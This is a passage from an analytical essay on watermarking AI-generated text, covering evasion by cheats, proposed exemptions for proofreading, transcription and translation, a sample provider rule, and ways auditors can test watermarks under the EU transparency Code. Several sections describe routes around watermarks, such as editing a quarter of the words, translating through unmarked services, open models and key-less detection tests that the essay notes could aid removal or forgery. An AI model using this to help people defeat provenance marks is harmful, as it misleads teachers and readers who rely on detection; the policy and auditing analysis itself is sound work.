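The usual reply to the misuse objection is that people determined to cheat don't need an exemption. When OpenAI was still holding back its watermark, Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, wrote that a cheat could choose one of several capable models that had none.

The companies' own statements support him. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely but a complete rewrite will, and that one can then argue about whether the text is still AI-generated. That argument is fair if a person rewrote the text, but not if another model did.

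OpenAI's watermark seems weaker than that, because detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. Rijo reports that even without editing, detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics than for psychology. OpenAI warned that good results under ideal conditions do "not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use".

Some AI-drafted essays also escape detection without any effort by the student. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 open-ended questions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in 39% of 200-token passages and in 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. The one-round calculation with c at 0.5 predicts almost complete detection at 400 tokens, so these models probably had much less freedom than the calculation assumes. Detection may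 work better for Claude, because these models are small and the detector used a plain average of the scores. Still, the 90% in the essay example is probably too high for short assignments.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware also gets unmarked text by default, as Meyer points out in *The AI watermark will flag the wrong writers*. These models are good enough for an essay. In June, Marble (2026), in *There is minimal downside to switching to open models*, put them only a few months behind the leaders. He also warned that running them yourself is at least two of expensive, complicated and slow. Other companies host open models for people who want to avoid this. Marble trusts those companies less with confidential data, but that is unlikely to stop someone who only wants an essay.

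OpenAI limits its watermark to the EU, so students elsewhere, such as in London, can get an unmarked essay by asking ChatGPT for one. Students in the EU have fewer well-known options, so an exemption would probably lead to more misuse there than elsewhere.

This reply is good for determined cheats, but many cheats aren't determined. A student who asks for an essay at midnight may not know which tools leave a mark, and changing a quarter of an 800-word essay by hand means replacing 200 words. Using an exemption in her usual chatbot would take much less effort. Uniform marking may therefore still stop some cheats, even though alternatives exist.

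So an exemption reduces detection only through people who would misuse it but would not otherwise have avoided the watermark. If 20 of the 40 would have used an unmarked tool anyway, uniform marking catches 72 AI-drafted essays, not 90, and the exemption lets 18 more escape detection instead of 36. There is no good evidence on the real proportion, but half seems a reasonable guess outside the EU, where avoiding the mark can be as simple as opening ChatGPT.

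For now an exemption would do even less harm, because few teachers can check for a watermark. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reported on 2 December that Scott Aaronson was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. If nobody in a department can read a watermark, it will deter only students who don't know it can't be read. An exemption would do more harm if Anthropic and OpenAI gave more universities access to their detectors, but uniform marking would then also put more honest students under suspicion.

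### Honest users who leave or keep quiet

Uniform marking can also push people who have done nothing wrong towards tools that don't add watermarks. If a translator or a press officer expects a watermark on their own work to cause trouble, switching to such a tool is the easiest way to avoid it.

The best figure on this comes from an old survey, which OpenAI ran in 2023 and Willison quotes from the Wall Street Journal's report. Nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't, and 69% believed that cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations. The 30% is best read as a ceiling, because people often say they will leave a product and then stay.

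Since August there have been reports of people switching, but apparently no public survey. 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026) reports that Business Insider found dozens of X posts from people who said they had cancelled Claude over the watermark, and interviewed four of them. One was Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy and paid at least $100 a month for Claude. He worried that the watermark would stay on text he had written himself when Claude only translated it, checked spelling, fixed citations or lightly summarised it. He was moving to Cursor and Grok.

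Villarroya was right to worry about translation, but probably not about spelling, because a few corrections can carry very little watermark. Exempting both would have addressed most of his concerns about his own writing, although he used Claude mainly for code. He may not have avoided watermarks for good, since the EU's marking duty also applies to xAI, which makes Grok.

Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no increase in cancellations. This is consistent with the posts, because a few dozen people would not show up in the figures of a company that had 300,000 business customers a year earlier. It was also only the first week. In September, InternetUA's *Claude втрачає платних користувачів* (2026) still listed the watermark among the main reasons why paying users were leaving, along with usage limits, restrictions on outside agents and missing image and video features, but it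 gave no numbers. Marble moved to open models over identity checks, before Anthropic announced the watermark. Anthropic has clearly lost some customers because of the watermark, but nothing published so far suggests that it has lost many.

More people may have stayed and looked for a way around the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues report that a free tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark received more than ten thousand stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had shown that it worked. The stars are weak evidence about honest users, because a star is only a bookmark, and some of the people who starred the tool were surely just curious, while others may have had something to hide.

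An exemption would not satisfy everyone who objects, since Daring Fireball's complaint covers new text as much as translations. Nemecek and colleagues say the August reaction happened because users could not check anything Anthropic told them, and an exemption they couldn't check would have the same problem.

Watermarking translations could encourage or discourage disclosure. A student who knows that her teacher can detect the watermark has a reason to say at the top of the essay that Claude translated it. But readers tend to trust work less once they learn that AI helped, so she also has a reason to use an unmarked tool and say nothing. Uniform marking encourages honesty only among people who stay with the marked tool and expect someone to check. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. If teachers came to accept translation as ordinary help, she would risk little by disclosing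 it, and the watermark would matter much less.

Willison thought a watermark put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals didn't add one. In the EU, the AI Act has mostly removed that disadvantage for text that every provider must mark, but not for exempt text. If Anthropic marks translations and a rival doesn't, only Anthropic will get the complaints. Competition could also lead a company to define "translation" or "editing" loosely, since a broad exemption would attract both honest translators and people who want unmarked essays.

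### Proofreading, transcription and translation

Exemptions for editing, translation and transcription would not be equally easy to abuse. The ease of abuse depends mostly on whether the model replaces the original words, because copying those words preserves any watermark already in them.

If someone asks a model to proofread a watermarked essay, the model copies nearly all of it, including the watermark. Eight corrections in 800 words spoil the scores of at most 40 words, which lowers the expected z-score from 7.1 to about 6.7. An exemption for proofreading would hide almost nothing if it covered only the copied words and small corrections. If it covered whatever a user chose to call proofreading, people could get entire rewrites without a watermark. Comparing the model's answer with the user's text would prevent that.

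Exempting transcripts would also make almost no difference to honest or dishonest users, because an accurate transcript repeats the speaker's words and so gains very little watermark. If the speaker was reading a watermarked text aloud, much of that text's watermark comes through, although different punctuation would weaken it. A service that accepts only audio gives users little opportunity to ask for new text.

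Translation is the exception, because it replaces every word and so mostly removes any watermark in the original. Under an exemption, the provider adds no new one. This makes the translation exemption the easiest to abuse, although it would also help honest writers the most.

However, Anthropic's policy prevents this only for people who translate with Claude. Anyone can run text from any model through a translation service that adds no mark. A translation exemption in Claude would therefore make misuse more convenient, but would not make any new misuse possible.

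### Exempting only text the provider did not write

A provider could keep most of the benefit by running its own detector on a document before translating it. It would watermark the translation only if the detector found the provider's watermark in the original.

In the essay example, suppose all 40 misusers used the same company's model to write and then translate their essays. A detector that recognised 90% of the originals would restore the watermark in 36 translations. At the 60% detection rate assumed for transformed essays, the teacher's check would flag about 22 of them, raising the total from 54 to about 76. If half of the 40 had used another company's model for the original, the total would be about 65.

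This would rarely affect honest students. The Portuguese essay in which Claude corrected only spelling and grammar would pass. If the student had asked Claude to rewrite the Portuguese heavily, the detector might find a watermark, in which case the English version would get one too. That would be reasonable, since the guidelines already require a mark on many such rewrites.

Like any detector, the check would miss short or heavily edited originals and any text from a model that doesn't watermark its output. It might also work better in some languages than others, which is a serious limitation for a translation tool. Nemecek and colleagues cite tests in which text quality and detection both varied across 11 languages.

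As with a classifier, customers lose little privacy if the software discards the result once it has decided whether to add the mark. The provider would briefly learn that a customer's document probably came from its model, but it would not need to know who asked for it.

A provider could catch more AI-written text, including passages too short for a watermark to be detected, by keeping a copy of every answer and searching the copies for a match. But it would have to store private conversations that it might otherwise delete. To catch an essay written from another account, it would also have to compare each customer's documents with those of strangers. Marking a few more translations doesn't justify that much surveillance.

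Giving each customer a separate key would be worse still. It would let the provider recognise text that a particular customer had generated earlier without storing that text. But Nemecek and colleagues explain that the provider could also identify the source of any text by checking which key matched, and that outsiders could not test whether it used separate keys or a single shared one. Anthropic's promise that nobody can trace its watermark to a user would no longer hold.

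## Stating the rule and checking that it is followed

If a provider exempts some tasks from its watermark, users must also trust it about which answers it leaves unmarked. The provider can reduce the need for trust by publishing a rule precise enough for others to test. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such a rule. Anthropic marks everything its supported models write, so it has never had to define what counts as a translation, and OpenAI has not said what makes text "eligible" for its watermark.

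Puccetti pointed out in January that the AI Act makes an exception for assistive uses but doesn't define them. The Commission has since listed examples but hasn't set a limit that software could measure, so each provider has to choose its own.

### A sample rule

This draft is for a provider that switches the watermark off for exempt tasks.

1. We watermark the text our models write, except under clause 2.
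2. We leave the watermark off when a model corrects, transcribes or faithfully translates content that the user supplied.
3. A correction may change up to one word in ten. A transcript or translation must keep every claim in the original and add none. It makes no difference what the user calls the task.
4. If we cannot tell what the task is, we watermark the answer.
5. If an answer contains both exempt and new text, we watermark the new text. If we cannot separate the two, we watermark the whole answer.
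6. We watermark a translation if our detector finds our watermark in the original.
7. We show this rule in every product it affects, and we announce changes before we make them.
8. If our detector finds a watermark, our model probably chose some of the words. This does not show whose ideas they express. If it finds none, a model may still have written the text.

The limit of one word in ten is somewhat arbitrary. Ordinary proofreading stays far below it, since eight corrections in 800 words is one word in a hundred. Some polishing that the Commission exempts would exceed it, but a provider is allowed to mark exempt text. The bigger drawback is that the software can't finish counting until the model has finished editing, so the provider would have to hold the answer back and, if the count was too high, generate it again with the watermark on.

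Clause 4 favours marking because leaving a new essay unmarked may break the law, while marking an exempt translation breaks only the provider's own rule. Users may therefore find their exempt text marked, but they can often avoid this by making a more specific request, such as "correct only the spelling and grammar".

The provider should explain the rule for each task, but it should not go further than clause 7 by telling users whether each answer has a watermark. Together with clause 6, such a notice would reveal the result of the provider's check on a particular document, so anyone could use it as a detector. They could paste in a stranger's essay, ask for a translation and read the notice to learn whether the provider's model had written the original. Someone trying to remove a watermark could keep editing until the notice changed. Without the notice, however, a user whose original had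 a watermark may not realise that the translation has one too.

Clause 8 would work better with a third possible result, "uncertain", which will often be the right one for a short translation. Google's detector for SynthID Text can return "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", and whoever runs it can adjust the two thresholds between them.

A provider that used a separate key for translations would have less control over what its detector reports. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires signatories to include any additional information held in a watermark in the detection result. If the watermark had a "translated" label, a signatory would have to disclose it.

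### Five borderline requests

The table applies the draft to five requests.

| Request | Watermark? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up this press release", where the model replaces 100 of 800 words | Yes | One word in eight is over the limit |
| "Translate my report and add a conclusion" | Only on the conclusion | Clause 5 separates new text from the translation |
| "Now put it into English", about an essay the model wrote earlier in the chat | Yes | The user did not supply the essay |
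| "Render this in clear English", sent by a legal app with a single contract clause | Yes, unless the developer has registered the app as a translation tool | The task is unclear |
| "Turn my dictated notes into full sentences", from someone who finds typing painful | Yes | The model changes far more than one word in ten |

The press officer may be surprised, because "clean up" sounds like correction. A button labelled "corrections only" would help more than any explanation of the rule, because it would tell the model to stay under the limit.

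If the user in the third example pastes the essay into a new chat, only clause 6 can catch it.

The draft is wrong about the last request. The Commission exempts assistive technology that only transforms what a disabled person has expressed, and these notes may well qualify. The provider could add an accessibility setting that lifts the limit on changed words but still forbids new claims. The provider shouldn't ask for proof of disability, so anyone could turn the setting on and get an unmarked rewrite of their own text, even in some cases where the guidelines require a mark. I'm reluctant to count that against the setting, but a provider's lawyers might.

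### What a model can say about its own watermark

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, already treats transforming a user's content differently from generating new content, but for safety reasons. Since February 2025 it has allowed a model to translate or otherwise transform some hazardous material that the user supplies, even if the model should not generate that material itself. The user already has the information, so a translation adds little danger. That reasoning doesn't settle whether to watermark the translation, because a watermark affects what later readers conclude about the text, and they may never see the original.

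Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, sets a very strict standard of honesty for what Claude sincerely asserts. An essay that Claude writes or translates at a user's request isn't Claude's own assertion, so Claude doesn't lie by translating an essay that the student will sign. But if she asks Claude whether the translation has a watermark, the standard does apply, and Claude should answer truthfully and say how sure it is.

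Claude usually can't be sure whether its answer is watermarked, because the model doesn't apply the watermark. Separate software called the sampler chooses randomly between likely words, and Anthropic says the watermark changes only this step. The chosen word then goes back into the model as part of the text so far, without the key or the word's scores, so a watermarked answer looks the same to the model as any other.

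A model can still report its provider's policy if the provider supplies it, but training alone is not enough. Claude Opus 3 came out in 2024, more than two years before Anthropic began watermarking, yet Anthropic now lists it among the watermarked models. If Opus 3 relied on its training, it might confidently state that its text contains no hidden mark. The model also has no access to the sampling settings that can make the watermark unreliable on some older models, including Opus 3.

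Under Anthropic's present policy, a good answer to the student would be that Claude's translations carry a watermark, that the watermark may or may not be detectable in a text this short, and that Claude can't check. Under the sample rule, Claude should say that translations of a user's own text normally have no watermark, but that it can't see the setting for this answer. Anthropic could include either policy in the instructions Claude receives at the start of a conversation.

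A teacher might instead paste in an essay and ask whether Claude wrote it. Claude has no key, so it should say that it can't tell and explain who can use the detector. A guess based on style would be worse than no answer, since the teacher may take it for a result from Anthropic.

### Testing each task

To show that it follows its rule, a provider could start with 300 human-written texts that vary in subject, length and language. The model would correct, translate, summarise and rewrite each text, and write something new of the same length on the same subject. People could also read the texts aloud for the model to transcribe. Because every task would use the same originals, differences in subject couldn't explain differences in detection.

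The provider would then run the detector on every answer, and on the untouched originals to measure the false positive rate. It would publish the results for each task and length, along with the exact requests and the threshold. The requests should go through the ordinary product, because a test on the bare model would miss mistakes by the software that identifies the task. Some requests should be deceptive, such as a "translation" that asks for three new paragraphs.

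The 300 texts need to differ from one another. Translating one document 300 times would give much weaker evidence, because the same key and the same four preceding tokens always produce the same scores.

Suppose the detector finds no watermark in any of the 300 translations. If the true detection rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The provider can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

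For long translations, this is good evidence that the watermark is off. If it were on, about 92% of 2,000-word translations would exceed the threshold in the one-round calculation. Even if the model's choices were so predictable that two draws gave the same word 95% of the time, the detector should still flag about seven of the 300.

For proofreading, finding no detections in 300 essays is almost no evidence that the watermark is off. An 800-word essay with eight corrections has an expected z-score of only 0.07, so the detector flags 0.13% of such essays with the watermark on and 0.1% with it off. The chance of no detections in 300 essays is therefore 68% with the watermark on and 74% with it off. A provider could leave the watermark on and still cite this result as evidence that it exempts proofreading.

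Pooling scores from many essays can distinguish a watermark that is off from one that is faint. When a tester adds up the z-scores of N essays, the total excess grows in proportion to N, but chance variation grows only with √N. The combined score is therefore √N times the average z-score. With an average of 0.0707, it reaches 3.09 at about 1,900 essays.

A tester who also has the originals needs far fewer essays. Eight corrections affect the scores of at most 40 of an essay's 800 words. Subtracting the original's score from the corrected essay's removes the chance variation from the other 760. This cuts both the variance and the number of essays needed to a tenth.

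If the detector shows a score for every word, the tester can ignore the copied words. In this example, each correction is a choice between two equally likely options, so about 150 corrections are enough, just as 150 words were for open-ended prose. At eight corrections per essay, that takes about 20 essays.

| What the tester sees | Proofread essays needed |
|---|---|
| Only "detected" or "not detected" | about 135,000 |
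| The total score of each corrected essay | about 1,900 |
| The total scores of each corrected essay and its original | about 190 |
| The score of each corrected word | about 20 |

At these numbers, the expected result just reaches the threshold, so a test would succeed about half the time. Doubling them raises the chance to about nine in ten. If half of the corrections have only one possible wording, all four numbers are roughly four times as high. More tournament rounds would lower them.

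Dao and colleagues found that detectors can exceed their intended false positive rate on human text, so a small positive average score might come from the key rather than from a watermark. Comparing with the originals also cancels any such bias in the copied words, because the tester subtracts each original's score.

The table implies that a detector that gives only yes or no is almost no use to an outside tester checking a proofreading exemption, while one that gives a score for each word lets the tester check it with little effort. Word scores would also help someone trying to remove or forge a watermark, so a provider could reasonably give them only to auditors.

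### Testing without the key

Outsiders can test a model for some watermarks even without a detector. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* describes tests for three families of watermark that don't require the key. The researchers tried them on seven watermarking schemes and five open models, and also ran them on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro at very little cost.

One test detects watermarks that make certain words more likely depending on the few tokens before them. Researchers ask the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 7 7 7 7" with a random word from a list of four fruits. They vary the verb and the repeated digit, and send each version many times. An ordinary model may choose mangoes most often, but that shouldn't depend much on whether the digit is 7 or 3. With a watermark, changing the digit can change which fruit the model chooses most often, while changing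 the verb doesn't, because the verb is too far back to affect the watermark. To check whether the pattern could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the results many times and count how often an equally strong pattern appears.

A different test catches watermarks that draw on a fixed sequence of secret numbers and start each answer at a random point in it. The same request with the same starting point always gives the same answer, so the model eventually repeats itself. If the sequence has k starting points, n requests should produce on average

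k × (1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ)

different answers. With 256 starting points, 1,000 requests for a story would yield only about 251 different stories, whereas an unmarked model would write a new one almost every time.

The third test is for schemes that switch the watermark off when a sequence of words has come up before. The researchers compare the model's choices before and after the switch.

None of these prompts is a translation or a correction, so a positive result wouldn't show how a provider treats exempt tasks. An auditor could adapt the fruit test by requesting translations of a sentence containing a word with two equally good English equivalents, placed where the four tokens before it in the translation hardly ever vary. If SynthID-Text gives the two equivalents different scores, a single round turns a 50:50 choice into 75:25. Changing one of those four tokens could reverse the preference,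 while changing an earlier sentence should not affect it. A hundred requests for each version would show a reversal clearly.

The same approach could work for proofreading, if an auditor repeatedly submitted a sentence whose error has two equally good corrections. The auditor would then not have to find the few words the model chose freely among hundreds it copied, which is the main difficulty of the whole-text test. Nobody seems to have published such a test. It would need many different sentences, because the two words might get equal scores in any one of them, and models also tend to choose some words over others depending on context, even without a watermark.

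This would be easier with OpenAI's API, which lets customers turn the watermark on or off, than with Claude, which has no such switch. A researcher could have the API translate the same texts with both settings and compare the word choices.

A negative result is harder to interpret, because the provider might use a method outside the three families or change keys often enough to obscure the pattern. The researchers also warn that knowing which watermark a model uses can help people remove or forge it, so a public audit of this kind carries some risk.

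### Who can use the detectors

The Code lets signatories withhold the detector for free-form text from the public while it could give misleading or low-confidence results. The lack of public tools, which Byrne reported had disappointed Aaronson, is therefore consistent with the Code for now. But the European Commission requires signatories to lift the restriction once more reliable methods have become standard.

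In the meantime, verified experts with a legitimate need must have free access, with no limit on the number of requests. A provider that has signed the Code therefore can't use a quota to stop a researcher from checking 1,900 essays. The eligible groups are much the same as those that can apply for Anthropic's private preview.

OpenAI plans to open-source its watermarking technology and add details to its technical report, according to Rijo. Researchers could then use their own keys on open models to measure how faint the mark is for each task, but they would not learn from this how ChatGPT decides which text is eligible.

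OpenAI's detector is open only to approved researchers and expert organisations, and Rijo reports that it shows only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. A yes-or-no result is not enough to check a proofreading exemption. Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether approved organisations see a numerical score for each text. A score matters more for checking an exemption than the number of organisations with access.

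### What the Code requires providers to show

Signatories to the Code must test their marking and detection under realistic conditions, both before putting a system on the market and regularly afterwards. They must measure error rates on marked and unmarked text of various lengths and kinds. Measuring error rates separately for proofreading, transcription and translation would fit this duty well, but the European Commission does not explicitly ask for it, and the Code does not require the results to be public.

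There is also no common test yet. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that providers will at first use their own. Two companies could both report a low error rate after testing quite different texts. She adds that signing the code doesn't guarantee compliance, which is for the authorities to judge.

Providers must document how they carry out the Code's measures, but only "at a high-level". Market surveillance authorities can request this documentation and access to the marking and detection systems if they give reasons, but researchers have no such right. *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a note by the law firm PLMJ, advises providers to prepare an audit trail as evidence. For a task-dependent rule, the most useful trail would include each version of the rule, with its effective date and test results.

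The Code requires signatories to correct well-supported compliance failures that outsiders report. This requirement would cover evidence that new essays were going unmarked, but probably not evidence that a provider was watermarking a fifth of the translations it had promised to exempt, because nothing in Article 50(2) forbids marking them. Users would have to rely on publicity, or perhaps on consumer law, to hold the provider to that promise.

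By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. They can offer a standard way to send a text to several detectors, add a publicly readable signpost that shows which detector to use, build a shared detector, or use another solution that works about as well. Puccetti had proposed a similar system, in which a central verifier would check a text's metadata and, if it found none, pass the text to each participating company.

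A signpost would work badly for text. If anyone could read it, it would reveal that a model had processed the text, even if only experts could use the detector. A provider that exempted translations from watermarking would also have to leave the signpost off them.

A shared detector would produce more false positives than a single company's detector. If ten companies' detectors each have a false positive rate of 0.1%, a text no model has touched has about a 1% chance of being flagged by at least one of them. The results would also mean different things depending on the company. Anthropic's watermark could appear on a faithful translation of someone's own essay, whereas one from a company using the sample rule would usually indicate new text or a heavy rewrite. A shared detector should therefore show the relevant company's rule next to each result.

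The Code provides for a voluntary task force in which signatories can work on common tests and share good practice. It would be the obvious place to agree on a standard set of proofreading, transcription and translation requests, because the AI Office intends to consult it before endorsing any benchmark. A separate voluntary task force for publishers deals with the visible EU label, as PLMJ explains, and has little to do with watermarks.

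Agreement on a benchmark would matter for enforcement. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, enforcement will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and could add results by task when it does.

### What an auditor still cannot see

A test shows how the software handles the auditor's requests, which may be clearer than those of real users. Some users paste three emails under "fix this pls" and then change their minds partway through the conversation. To measure how often the software misjudges such requests, someone would have to read private conversations. The Code does not require providers to keep prompts, and its logging rules cover only the model's output.

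An auditor also cannot tell where a user's text came from. If a user submits an essay written by a model that doesn't watermark its output, the provider can translate it without adding a watermark and still fully comply with the sample rule.

Outsiders also can't tell whether all customers share one key, as Nemecek and colleagues warned. An authority with access to the marking system might be able to check this, but a researcher who only submits texts to a detector could not.

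A provider could also change its threshold or its task classifier the day after an audit. The Code partly guards against this by letting users of a detector request a digitally signed result with a timestamp and a code that identifies the exact text. An auditor could detect a change in the detector by submitting the same texts every month and comparing the signed results. To catch a change in the classifier, the auditor would have to send new requests through ordinary accounts so that the provider could not recognise them as a test.

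The provider could fill part of the remaining gap by publishing monthly totals of the answers it left unmarked, by product and task, without storing labels under customers' names. If the share of "translations" doubled in a month with university deadlines, an auditor would know to investigate that category without having read any conversations.
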